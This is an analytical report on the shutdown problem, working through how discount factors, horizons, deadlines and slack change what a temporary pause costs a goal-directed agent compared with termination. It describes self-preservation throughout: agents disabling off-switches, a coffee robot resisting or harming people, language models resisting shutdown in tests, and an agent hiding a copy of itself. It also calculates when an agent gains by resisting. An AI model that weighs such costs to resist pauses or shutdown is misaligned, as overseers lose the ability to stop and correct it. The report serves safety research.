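# Why long horizons and deadline slack can make temporary pauses cheap for goal-directed agents

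## The argument that long horizons make agents resist being stopped

A goal-directed agent picks its actions by how well it expects them to bring about some outcome, such as a delivered cup of coffee. AI safety researchers have long worried that such an agent would try to keep people from switching it off, since it achieves nothing once it is off. The worry grows with how far ahead the agent looks, because an agent that cares about the next thousand years has more to lose from being switched off than one that cares about the next ten minutes. This is called the horizon argument, and it is about permanent stops. Many stops are temporary, and whether the argument applies to them is a separate question.

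Words like "wants" and "cares about" are shorthand here, since the argument holds whether an agent really wants things or only acts as if it does. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) suggests that anyone who objects to such words can imagine the second kind of agent.

### Steps, rewards and patience

The usual model divides time into steps. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward, and it aims to make the total reward as large as possible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, presents a set of small test worlds that follow this model. A simulated robot moves one square at a time across a grid. It loses one point per step and gains fifty for reaching the goal square, and the run ends after at most a hundred steps. That limit works as a deadline because the robot can gain nothing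 from further work after it.

Reaching a square is a completion goal, which rewards the agent once, when it finishes the task. An ongoing goal rewards the agent at every step it is active. For example, a robot might earn a point for each minute it keeps a greenhouse warm.

Many models also give the agent a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 due at the next step counts as 0.9 now, and the same reward due one step later counts as 0.81. A patient agent has γ near 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9, 100 when γ is 0.99, and 1,000 when γ is 0.999.

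*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses the standard result that a steady reward of r per step, continuing forever, is worth r/(1−γ) today. At γ = 0.99, an endless stream of one-point rewards is therefore worth 100 points now. The word "horizon" is slightly misleading here, because rewards don't stop counting at step 100. A reward that far off still counts for about 37 percent of its face value.

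An agent's discount factor need not come from its task. Leike and colleagues applied no discounting in their test worlds, but the agents they trained there discounted future rewards anyway because doing so helped training. An agent's patience may therefore reflect its builders' methods more than its task.

### Why a stop looks so costly

The argument that a machine would have reason to resist the off-switch, even if nobody programmed in a drive to survive, goes back to a 2008 paper by Omohundro. Even a robot indifferent between existing and not existing has to avoid a shutdown that would keep it from its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites this as the standard reply to people who have argued that a machine would resist only if it were given such a drive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument to intermediate aims that raise the chance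 of success for a wide range of final goals, with self-preservation as the standard example. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a version based on options, in which an agent cannot leave the shutdown state once it enters and so loses the power to bring about anything it might later aim at.

The strength of this incentive depends on how patient the agent is. Take an agent with an ongoing goal that earns it one point per step. A permanent stop loses it about 10 points if its discount factor γ is 0.9 and about 1,000 if γ is 0.999. The agent would do better to give up any smaller number of points if that reliably prevented the stop, whether by taking a detour, paying a bribe or disabling a switch. All of these count as resistance, which here means any action an agent takes to prevent or undo an interruption its overseers want. *Formal Analysis* reaches the same conclusion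 with a starker choice, between confronting the humans who might shut the agent down and cooperating with them indefinitely. As γ approaches 1, the long-term reward that confrontation would secure weighs very heavily in that choice. Thornley has also proved that more patient agents will give up more to influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button.

An agent that looks only a few steps ahead is no use for running a long project, so designers cannot simply build impatient agents to avoid resistance to shutdown. Thornley therefore sees a "worrying trade-off" between patience and the ability to shut an agent down.

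The argument has gaps. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals at once, and that respect for people's wishes may be among them. Staying switched on then serves one goal but conflicts with another, so we can't conclude that the agent will resist being stopped without knowing how much weight it gives each goal. This objection seems right, and it limits how many agents the argument covers. It is much weaker for an agent with a single goal that depends on its own continued work. A permanent stop is close to a total loss for that agent, and it is the hardest case for anyone who hopes that agents will tolerate interruptions.

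### The coffee robot, held up for five minutes

The best-known illustration is the remark "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Russell imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. He argues that it would have a strong incentive to disable its own off-switch, or even to kill anyone who might get in its way. The errand is deliberately simple, and the incentive requires no ambition or malice. In this case it also requires only a short horizon, because the goal is minutes away and the robot fails completely if it is stopped before the coffee arrives.

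*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes a fuller version of the argument from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Russell writes that the robot will understand that "it will fail in its objective if it is switched off" before the job is done. That is true provided nobody switches it on again. Suppose instead that a cleaner holds the robot at a doorway for five minutes while the floor dries, then lets it through. The robot delivers the coffee five minutes late. If the person who ordered it is at the same desk all morning, the delay hardly matters, and fighting the cleaner to avoid it would not be worth it.

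In one of the DeepMind test worlds, the robot's route to the goal runs through a square that has a 50 percent chance of freezing it in place until the run ends. The robot can disable the freezing mechanism by pressing a button elsewhere on the grid, which makes its route longer. A robot that maximizes its score presses the button. Leike and colleagues call the freeze an interruption and include routine maintenance among the reasons for wanting one, but a robot frozen in their test never resumes its task.

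A freeze that lasts only five steps costs the robot far fewer points than a permanent one. In this report's own calculation, which assumes a ten-step route, an undisturbed robot scores 40, a robot frozen to the end scores −100, and a robot frozen for five steps and then released scores 35. The loss therefore falls from 140 points to 5 with the same grid and the same goal. The robot would gain by walking up to 69 extra steps to the button to avoid an even chance of the permanent freeze, but only up to two to avoid an even chance of the five-step freeze.

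The comparison works because the robot values staying active only as a means, so a pause matters only as much as it hinders the errand. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) distinguishes this ordinary worry about shutdown from a stranger one, in which an agent comes to treat self-preservation as an end in itself. Such an agent would count each idle minute as a loss, even if the pause barely affected the errand.

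### Four kinds of interruption

People use "shutdown" for many different events. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines resisting shutdown as a single behaviour, triggered by news that a model will be "shut down, deactivated, deleted, replaced, paused, or retired". This grouping makes sense for a developer who wants a model to accept all of these events calmly. But the list mixes at least four kinds of event that differ in what an agent stands to lose, and only one of them, a pause, leaves the agent able to continue pursuing its present goal.

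In a pause, the agent stops and later resumes the same goal. The literature has had a term for something similar for years. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau call a learning agent "interruptible" if its operators can force it to do nothing for a period of time.

A termination is an interruption after which the agent never pursues the goal again. The state of the hardware does not determine whether an interruption is a termination. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, describes shutdown as an AI suspending itself safely to disk when a button is pressed, which could be a pause or a termination depending on whether anyone later loads the file. Arbital's *Corrigibility* does not make this distinction when it says that a suspended AI will be unable to fulfil its usual goals. This is true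 during the suspension, but the AI may be able to pursue those goals again if someone reloads it.

An agent's goal can be changed without interrupting its work. In Arbital's example, programmers alter a stamp-collecting agent to prefer bottle caps. The agent stays just as active, but the future will contain fewer stamps, so the change is a loss when judged by the original goal. It may even be a worse loss than terminating the agent, if the altered agent starts trading its stamps for caps.

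When an agent is replaced, another system takes over its work. The first agent's own pursuit of its goal ends, but the goal may not suffer at all. If a newer robot brings the coffee, a robot that cared only about the coffee arriving has little reason to object. If the successor serves some other purpose, the old goal fares as it would if the agent were terminated. Thorstad mentions a DeepMind test in which three leading language models stopped resisting shutdown once the testers explained that a more capable system would replace them. This only loosely supports the idea that a good successor reduces how much a stop sets back the agent's goal, because telling the models how to shut themselves down worked just as well.

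A real interruption can affect an agent and its goal differently. Engineers may pause an agent to edit its goal, so that it resumes with a new one, such as collecting bottle caps. Yudkowsky worries about the opposite case, in which an agent obediently halts after hiding a copy of itself to carry on the old goal. He wants a shutdown to rule this out.

### The counterpoint and its conditions

A patient agent values later results almost as much as immediate ones, so a permanent stop would make it lose nearly everything it expects to achieve. For the same reason, it loses only a very small share of that total if a pause delays its work slightly, and it may lose nothing if the deadline is generous.

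This holds only if the pause ends. An agent told to pause also has to consider the non-resumption risk, ε (epsilon), the chance that the announced pause turns out to be a termination. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes a case that shows why an announcement alone may be weak evidence that a pause will end. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control directive cut off every foreign national's access to two leading models made by the AI company Anthropic. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models entirely. After training a filter against the weakness that had prompted the order, it restored access in stages, and the public model was back worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the directive. The case involves a withdrawn product rather than an agent with a task, but on the first day an outsider had no sure way to know that the withdrawal was temporary.

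The goal also has to be intact when the agent resumes. A coffee robot that restarts with its instructions erased or replaced has not just been paused. Existing rules give an agent little assurance on either point. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies what people must preserve during a stop or when operation may resume.

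The opportunity must also still be there after the pause. Suppose the coffee is for a meeting at 9:00 and the robot needs ten more minutes of work. Whether a pause makes it late depends on its slack, which is the time left before the deadline minus the working time still needed. At 8:40 the robot has ten minutes of slack, so after a five-minute hold at the doorway it can still deliver the coffee by 8:55. At 8:48 it has only two minutes of slack, and the same hold makes the coffee three minutes late.

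## What a pause costs an agent that discounts the future

With ten minutes of slack, the coffee robot loses nothing from a five-minute pause, because coffee at 8:55 is worth as much to it as coffee at 8:50. But an agent that discounts the future loses some value from any pause, even without a deadline, because each step of delay slightly reduces the value of all its later rewards. How much it loses depends on the length of the pause, the discount factor γ and the kind of goal the agent has.

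### Deriving the cost for an ongoing goal

Suppose an agent with an ongoing goal earns one point for each step it is active, and discounts future points by a factor of γ per step. If it stays active indefinitely, its total value, V, is 1/(1−γ).

If the agent is stopped for k steps, starting immediately, it again has an endless stream of points ahead of it when it resumes, worth V at that moment. At the start of the pause, that stream is k steps away, so it is worth only γ^k·V. The pause therefore reduces the value of the agent's future points by V − γ^k·V, or (1−γ^k)·V. Adding up the discounted values of the missed points gives the same answer.

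An agent that is terminated loses all of V, while the pause makes it lose only a share of V, equal to 1−γ^k. This share doesn't depend on V, so it is the same whether the agent earns one point per step or a thousand. The derivation assumes that the agent is certain to resume and that it will earn at the same rate after the pause as before.

The table shows this report's own calculation for a ten-step pause.

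| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Points lost in a termination | Points lost in a ten-step pause | Pause as a share of termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 9.6 | 9.6% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.96 | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 10 | 0.1% |

For short pauses, the share of its total that an agent loses is roughly the length of the pause divided by the effective horizon. A 10-step pause with a horizon of 1,000 steps gives 1 percent, which matches the third row. The approximation fails for long pauses. Even the patient agent in that row would lose about 63 percent of its total if it paused for 1,000 steps, the full length of its horizon.

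### One step of delay compared with a shutdown

The one-step version of this arithmetic appears in work on attainable utility preservation, a safety method that *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced to limit an agent's side effects. The method gives the agent extra goals besides its real one and penalizes any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them, compared with doing nothing.

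In Turner and colleagues' example, the only extra goal gives one point for each step the agent is not shut down. The agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. They value disabling the switch at once at 1/(1−γ) and doing nothing for one step at γ/(1−γ), since the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The two values differ by exactly 1, which matches the delay formula for a one-step pause. The difference in value between disabling the switch and actually being shut down is 1/(1−γ), which is 250 at their default setting of γ = 0.996.

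Turner and colleagues considered the small number a problem, because a penalty of 1 is too weak to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. In their test, an agent using a version of the method that compared only single steps did disable the switch. They fixed this by having the agent simulate doing nothing for several more steps, so that the comparison included the shutdown. The original version had treated a shutdown as a delay, and applying the horizon argument to a short pause makes the reverse mistake of treating a delay as a shutdown.

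### The share falls but the loss grows

As the agent becomes more patient, its loss from the pause rises from 6.5 points to almost 10, because a patient agent counts all ten missed points at nearly full value. The loss still becomes a smaller share of the agent's total, as the last column of the table shows, but only because the total grows much faster than the loss.

If an agent can prevent the pause by giving up a fixed number of points, its choice depends on how many points the pause would make it lose. Suppose prevention means giving up eight points at once. The agent with γ = 0.9 would accept the pause because it would lose only 6.5 points, while the agent with γ = 0.99 would lose 9.6 and so would prevent it. Agents with a γ above about 0.95 would prevent the pause (own calculation).

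*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes a result that goes back to the mathematician David Blackwell. Any decision problem with finitely many states and actions has a critical discount factor above which the same way of acting remains best. So if giving up eight points is best for an agent whose discount factor is above that threshold, making the agent more patient would not reverse the decision.

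However patient the agent is, it will never give up more than ten points to avoid a ten-step pause. The amount it would give up to avoid termination has no such limit, because it rises with V. Thornley's result that patient agents give up more to influence their shutdown button is therefore compatible with a fixed limit on what they would give up to avoid a pause.

Dewanto and Gallagher set out a formula that explains why a pause takes a smaller share of an agent's value as γ approaches 1, even though the loss itself does not shrink to zero. For a γ close to 1, an agent's value is roughly its long-run average reward divided by 1−γ, plus a fixed number called the bias, which measures how far the early rewards run ahead of the average or behind it. An agent that pauses for ten steps and then earns one point per step has the same long-run average as an agent that never pauses, but its bias is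 −10. Because the pause changes only the bias, the loss stays at about ten points as γ approaches 1, while the first part of the formula grows without limit.

The share of V lost to a pause matters when the alternative puts the agent's whole future at risk. Suppose an agent must choose between a ten-step pause and a 2 percent chance of termination. If it takes the risk, it loses 2 percent of V on average. At γ = 0.999 the pause reduces V by only 1 percent, so the agent does better to pause. At γ = 0.99 the pause reduces V by 9.6 percent, and the agent does better to take the risk.

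### Goals that pay once

Suppose an agent with a completion goal will finish its task in T steps and then receive a single reward of 1. That reward is worth γ^T now, and a pause of k steps reduces its value to γ^(T+k). The loss is γ^T(1−γ^k), which shrinks as T grows. Termination would lose the full γ^T, so the pause loses a fraction 1−γ^k of that, the same fraction as for an ongoing goal.

A single reward is never worth more than its face value, however patient the agent is. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the number of points lost to a pause therefore shrinks towards zero, along with the share of the reward's value that is lost. If a reward of 100 points is due in 100 steps, a ten-step pause reduces its discounted value by 3.5 points at γ = 0.99, 0.9 points at γ = 0.999, and 0.1 points at γ = 0.9999 (own calculation).

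The loss is also tiny for a very impatient agent, but this is less reassuring because the agent has almost nothing to lose. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away is worth less than a hundredth of a point to it. The loss is largest between these extremes, when the agent's effective horizon is about as long as the time it needs to finish.

A pause affects the two kinds of goal differently. If the greenhouse robot stops for ten minutes, it loses ten minutes of warmth that it can't make up by working later, while the coffee robot can still deliver its one cup of coffee after the same pause. A patient agent with a completion goal and no deadline therefore loses the least from a pause, and it would give up hardly anything to avoid one.

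Some goals combine a one-time reward with a penalty for each step. The robot in DeepMind's test world gets its reward once, on arrival, but loses a point at every step, so each frozen step lowers its score even though the score isn't discounted. Designers often add a penalty like this to make an agent work quickly, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid pauses, which the errand alone would not.

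### Agents that do not discount at all

An agent with γ equal to 1 values a point earned a million steps from now as much as a point earned now. If its goal is ongoing, its points add up to infinity with or without a pause, so the totals can't be used to compare the two. One common solution is to judge the agent by its long-run average reward per step.

A finite pause, even one of a thousand years, does not lower an agent's long-run average reward. If an agent that earns one point per step pauses for ten steps and then works for a million, its average is about 0.99999 points per step, and the average approaches 1 as the agent keeps working. In *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore call this a weakness of the measure, because it cannot distinguish between two agents that differ only in how much they earn early on.

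Ignoring any finite loss is also weak evidence that an agent would accept a pause, because such an agent also ignores what it loses by resisting. It would score just as well if it spent a million steps resisting a ten-step pause, so it has no reason under this measure to prefer either course. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a refinement that breaks such ties in favor of the agent with more early reward. Under that rule, the agent would again give up up to ten points to avoid the pause, just like a very patient agent that discounts.

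Indifference to delay can also lead an agent to put off its work forever. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) remarks that "immortal agents are lazy" and gives the example of an agent that can collect a reward only once, where the reward rises towards 1 the longer the agent waits. If the agent has a fixed lifespan, it does best to wait until the last moment. If it lives forever, it can always get more by waiting longer, so it never collects the reward, even though no single delay makes it worse off.

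### Calendar time and working time

All the formulas so far assume that discounting continues while the agent is paused. Whether it continues depends on which clock the agent uses to discount.

On a calendar clock, the value of a future reward shrinks as time passes. *About Time* (2025) weights a reward earned at clock time t by γ^t, however many decisions the agent made before then. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, apply the same principle to agents that play games such as Pac-Man in real time. The ghosts keep moving while the agent plans, and a decision that takes k frames of the game multiplies the value of everything after it by γ^k. For such an agent, a pause of k frames reduces the value of later rewards by the full fraction 1−γ^k.

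On a working clock, discounting advances only when the agent acts, so a pause adds no discounting. The agent's next reward is worth the same after the pause as before it, so an agent with no deadline loses nothing by pausing, whatever the value of γ.

In *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025) trained a system to decide which of six elevators should answer each call in a university building. Their simulation advances in intervals of a tenth of a second, but the controller decides only when somebody presses a button, and at night hours can pass between calls. They tried discounting once per interval and, separately, once per decision.

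An hour without calls contains 36,000 intervals. With γ = 0.9999 per interval, rewards after that hour keep less than 3 percent of their value (own calculation). With the same γ applied once per decision, they keep 99.99 percent. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet found that discounting per decision gave better rewards and shorter waits for passengers, partly because long gaps made learning unstable with discounting per interval. They chose per-decision discounting for these results, without considering how the controller would value an interruption.

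*Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) considers an agent that chooses how long each action lasts and receives a single reward at the end. If discounting applies once per action, the agent favors longer actions, because it then needs fewer of them and its reward is discounted less. Time spent within an action adds no discounting, so a pause during an action would not reduce the reward either.

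Which clock makes sense depends partly on what the discount factor represents. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish a preference for earlier rewards from a chance, at each step, that something outside the agent's control ends its run. A preference for earlier rewards naturally follows the calendar, but a risk of being cut off may or may not continue during a pause. The risk that a robot wears out from moving stops when the robot stops, while the risk that its owners cancel the project continues, so in that case a pause lowers the reward the agent can expect.

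Even on a calendar clock, a discount factor means little without the length of a time step. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), which trains a controller for an experimental engine, adjusts γ whenever the time between decisions changes, to keep the controller's horizon constant in physical time. Without such an adjustment, the same γ can describe very different agents. At γ = 0.999, an agent that acts once a second has an effective horizon of about 17 minutes, and an hour's pause reduces its total discounted reward by 97 percent (own calculation). An agent that acts once a day has a horizon of almost three years, and the same pause reduces its total by about 0.004 percent.

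### Discounting that is steeper for the near future

Multiplying by the same γ at every step is called exponential discounting. Experiments suggest that for people, a reward's value instead falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. The usual model of this is hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+κt), where κ (kappa) sets how steep the fall is. An artificial agent might also discount this way. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) explains that an agent facing a known, constant risk of being cut off will discount exponentially, while one unsure of the size of that risk may discount hyperbolically.

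For a hyperbolic agent, a pause takes away a larger share of a reward's value when the reward is closer. With κ = 0.1, a ten-step pause takes away a third of the value of a reward due in ten steps, but only about 1 percent of the value of one due in 1,000 steps (own calculation). For an exponential agent, the share would be the same in both cases.

This can make an agent change its mind. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a human example. Many people would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Suppose the agent above is offered a 20 percent larger reward for accepting a ten-step pause just before it finishes. With 1,000 steps to go, it prefers the pause and the larger reward, but with ten steps to go, it prefers to finish without pausing. If it agreed to the pause early on, it would have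 a reason to resist when the time came.

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that exponential discounting is the only rule of this kind that never produces such reversals, and that hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future. For an ongoing goal, a hyperbolic agent is therefore much like one that does not discount, in that a pause causes a finite loss against an infinite total.

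### Ten million years for one percentage point

The most extreme version of this trade comes from *Astronomical Waste* (2003), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what humanity loses if it is slow to develop the technology to settle other star systems. The absolute loss is enormous. By one of the paper's estimates, humanity loses the potential for 10^29 human lives with each second of delay, because the energy of countless stars goes unused. This seems to mean that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should hurry.

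Bostrom concludes that avoiding permanent failure matters more than settling space quickly, because a delay loses only a minute share of the total value. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can change the timing of settlement by years or decades at most. They can also change the chance that it happens at all. By this reasoning, reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

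Suppose a settled future would last a billion years and be equally valuable every year. Reducing the chance of losing it by one percentage point adds an average of 10 million years, or 1 percent of the total. Starting 10 million years late, with the end date unchanged, takes away the same amount. Galaxies last for several billion years, so the true figure is over 10 million. A century's delay loses only one ten-millionth of the billion-year total. The same trade-off would apply to an artificial agent whose goal produced value at a steady rate over such a period. It would do better to accept a pause of a million years than an extra one-percentage-point risk of termination.

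The 10-million-year figure depends on valuing the distant future as much as the present. Bostrom says that his conclusion could hold under some discounting, but the figure itself could not hold under much. If value shrinks by 1 percent a year, a one-point reduction in risk is worth one year of delay (own calculation). A delay of 10 million years is justified only if the yearly discount is about one part in a billion or less. The trade also depends on the future being just as good after a late start.

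Bostrom makes an exception for people who care mainly about those already alive. Speed matters much more to them because they have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that existing people die of old age before the benefits arrive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes this view and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting to avoid delay. The difference arises because settlement that starts a century late still has almost all of its billion years left, but comes too late for nearly everyone alive today.

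## How deadlines and closing opportunities change the cost

Settling other star systems a century late keeps almost all of its value because the stars will still be there, but a report due on Friday may be worthless to its reader on Monday. When a goal has a deadline like this, an agent can lose everything by finishing late, even if it does not discount the future. How much the agent loses by pausing then depends mostly on how much time it has to spare.

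Discounting would add to these losses, so the calculations below leave it out (γ = 1) unless otherwise stated. They also assume that the agent is certain to resume.

### Pauses that fit within the slack

Suppose an agent needs 20 days of work to write a report due in 30 days, which gives it 10 days of slack. If its reward depends only on meeting the deadline, a pause of 10 days or less doesn't reduce that reward. An 11-day pause makes the report a day late, and the agent loses the whole reward, just as it would if it were terminated.

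Softer deadlines avoid this jump. If the agent lost two points for each day the report was late, it would lose two points after an 11-day pause and ten after a 15-day pause.

A discounting agent rewarded when it finishes would still lose the share 1−γ^k of the reward's value, because a pause within the slack makes it finish later, though still on time. It would lose nothing if the reward always came on the due date.

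Project planners call slack "float". The US Government Accountability Office's *Definitions of Total Float and Free Float* defines an activity's total float as how long it can slip before the whole program finishes late. With zero float, each day of delay pushes the finish date back a day. Negative float is the time a program has to make up to meet a fixed date.

How much slack an agent has depends on which deadline its goal refers to. An activity may have float for the program as a whole but none for the activity that follows it. In an example from GAO, an activity slips by two days without moving the finish date, but the next activity starts two days late. A pause of that length would not stop an agent trying to finish the program on time, but an agent trying to hand over its own part on time would miss its deadline.

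An agent needs a complete plan to estimate its slack accurately. GAO's *Best Practice 7* warns that unreasonably high float (slack in a schedule) may mean that planners left something out. An agent that overlooked a step of its task would likewise overestimate its slack, and might accept a pause that makes it late.

Computer scientists call the same quantity "laxity" when they schedule jobs on a processor. In *Application of non-uniform laxity to EDF for aperiodic tasks* (2009), a job with positive laxity can wait in a queue, and a job with zero laxity has to start at once. The scheduler discards a job with negative laxity because it has missed its deadline.

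Under a common scheduling rule called least laxity first, the processor runs the job with the least slack. The other jobs can wait without missing their deadlines as long as they have slack left. *FREESH* (2025), a system for running language models on shared chips, applies this rule to users' requests and may interrupt one request to serve another that has less slack. *HexAGenT* (2026) uses the rule as a baseline for scheduling whole workflows of AI agents.

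*FREESH* has to predict how much processing each request still needs, because nobody knows in advance how long a model's answer will be. If the prediction is too low, a request that seemed to have slack may finish late.

### When nobody knows how long the work will take

Let F(t) be the chance that an agent finishes its task within t days of work. With t days left before the deadline, it succeeds with probability F(t). If it first pauses for L days, it has t−L days left and succeeds with probability F(t−L). The pause therefore lowers its chance of success by F(t) − F(t−L).

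If an agent has t days until its deadline, a pause of L days lowers its chance of success by the probability that the work takes more than t−L days but no more than t. If the work takes t−L days or less, the agent still finishes on time, and if it takes more than t days, the agent would have been late even without the pause. Termination removes the agent's whole chance of success, F(t), which is the probability that the work takes no more than t days.

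The table (own calculation) assumes a 3-day pause and a task whose duration is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 days and a standard deviation of 5 days. Each row describes a separate agent with the same task but a different deadline.

| Days left | Chance of success without a pause | Chance after a 3-day pause | Percentage points lost | Pause as a share of termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
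| 40 | 99.997% | 99.97% | 0.03 | 0.03% |
| 30 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 5.8 | 6% |
| 24 | 78.8% | 57.9% | 20.9 | 27% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 27.4% | 22.6 | 45% |
| 16 | 21.2% | 8.1% | 13.1 | 62% |
| 12 | 5.5% | 1.4% | 4.1 | 75% |

The loss in the chance of success rises as the deadline gets tighter, peaks at almost 24 percentage points when about 21 days are left, and then falls, because an agent with 12 days left for 20 days' work will probably fail with or without a pause. If success were worth 1,000 units, that agent would give up at most 41 to prevent the pause, compared with 209 for the agent with 24 days left and less than one for the agent with 40.

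The values in the last column rise as the deadline approaches. With 40 days left, the loss from a pause is about one three-thousandth of the loss from termination, but with 12 days left it is three quarters. This reverses the earlier result for patient agents, because a tight deadline can make a short pause nearly as bad as a permanent stop, however patient the agent is.

The share does not rise steadily for every task. Suppose a task is equally likely to need 2 days or 20. With 21 days left, a 3-day pause halves the chance of success, from 100 to 50 percent. With 10 days left, the chance is 50 percent with or without the pause, because the agent can finish only if the task needs 2 days, and the pause still leaves enough time for that.

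Planners can estimate the curve F for a real project. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* gives a shortest, most likely and longest duration for each remaining activity in building a house. Installing drywall, for instance, will most likely take four days but could take as few as three or as many as six. A computer then draws random durations thousands of times and records each finish date. The original schedule, built from single estimates, had predicted that the house would be finished on February 10. The simulation gave a 7 percent chance of finishing by then and a 70 percent chance by March 2.

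Suppose the house is due on March 2 and all work stops for the roughly three weeks between those dates. Under the original schedule, the builders have exactly enough slack to absorb the pause and still finish on time, but in the simulation the pause cuts their chance of doing so from 70 percent to 7 percent.

### A long task can have a tight deadline

An agent can have a long horizon and no slack. Suppose its task is to take 365 daily readings by a date 365 days away. Pausing for even one day makes the task impossible. The coffee robot at 8:40 has only ten minutes of work left, yet it can wait another ten minutes at the doorway and still be on time.

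Scheduling research distinguishes a job's length from its slack, or laxity. *An O(log log m)-competitive Algorithm for Online Machine Minimization* (2017) defines relative laxity as a job's laxity divided by the time between its arrival and its deadline. Relative laxity is one half for the coffee errand at 8:40 and zero for the year of readings. *Deadline Scheduling as Restless Bandits* (2016) applies a rule that puts one job ahead of another if it has less laxity and more work left. If one job has less laxity but the other has more work left, the rule does not rank them.

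A short pause is less likely to decide whether a long task succeeds, however, because the length of a long task is usually harder to predict. A task that needs 200 days on average, with a standard deviation of 50 days, and is due in 240 days has a 79 percent chance of success. The 20-day task with 24 days left has the same chance, but a 3-day pause lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the 200-day task (own calculation).

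A long project may still meet its deadline after a short pause, even if it has no slack on average. If a project takes 365 days on average, give or take 30, and is due in 365, a one-day pause lowers its chance of success from 50 percent to just under 49. The same pause does much more harm to the year of readings because its working time is known exactly.

### Opportunities that close at random

Many opportunities have no fixed deadline but may disappear on any day, perhaps because a rival finishes first or a customer loses interest. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of losing its opportunity each day. The chance that the opportunity survives a 10-day pause is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent, so the pause reduces the agent's expected reward by about 18 percent even without discounting (γ = 1) (own calculation).

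If an opportunity has a constant daily risk h of disappearing, a pause of k days reduces its expected value by a share 1−(1−h)^k. This risk has the same effect as exponential discounting, with 1−h in place of γ. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of a food store that another animal may raid and a loan that the borrower may not repay.

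An agent that values the future as much as the present therefore acts as if γ were 0.98 when it faces this 2 percent daily risk, which gives it an effective horizon of 50 days. Lowering the risk would lengthen that horizon, but making the agent more patient would not. At a daily risk of 0.1 percent, the same 10-day pause reduces expected value by only 1 percent.

Uncertainty about the risk can reduce the expected loss from a long pause. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to have a rival or not. The daily risk is 4 percent with a rival and zero without one. The average risk is still 2 percent, and the expected loss from a 10-day pause is 17 percent, much as before. But the expected loss from a 100-day pause is 49 percent, compared with 87 percent at a known risk of 2 percent (own calculation), because there may be no rival.

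A rival can also create a deadline that is known in advance. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) models a startup and an investor who both know the date after which their project will be worthless, for example because a competitor expects to receive a patent. The project has two stages, such as building a prototype and then the finished product. If the investor is doubtful, the startup promises to report on a set date whether it has completed the first stage. If it hasn't, the investor stops funding the project, because it is now unlikely to succeed in time.

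A pause that made an agent miss such an interim date could become a termination, even if the agent had slack before the final deadline. Timing also matters because a pause can do more harm when more stages remain. Suppose each of two stages takes 10 days on average, with the same chance of completion on every day of work, and 10 days are left. A 5-day pause removes 66 percent of the chance of success if both stages remain, but only 38 percent if the first is already complete (own calculation).

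Some opportunities shrink gradually. As the universe expands, galaxies move permanently out of humanity's reach every year. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) puts the relative loss at about one part in five billion a year and argues that this fraction matters more than the number of galaxies lost. At that rate, a delay of 10 million years would reduce what humanity could reach by only about 0.2 percent (own calculation).

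For people alive today, the opportunity to benefit from advanced technology closes about a hundred million times faster. In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom assumes an average remaining life expectancy of 40 years and a constant risk of death, which implies a risk of about 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, about 22 percent of people would die during a ten-year delay (own calculation). Bostrom weighs this loss against the safety research that a delay would allow and finds that the best delay is typically less than ten years, unless the initial danger is very high and safety research progresses slowly.

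### Growth with a fixed end date

An agent that builds on its earlier results can lose more from a pause than the gains it would have made during the missed steps. Suppose it manages a fund that grows by 1 percent at each step it is active, and it aims to have as much money as possible on a fixed date. A 10-step pause leaves it with ten fewer rounds of growth, which makes the final sum about 9.5 percent smaller (1 − 1/1.01^10).

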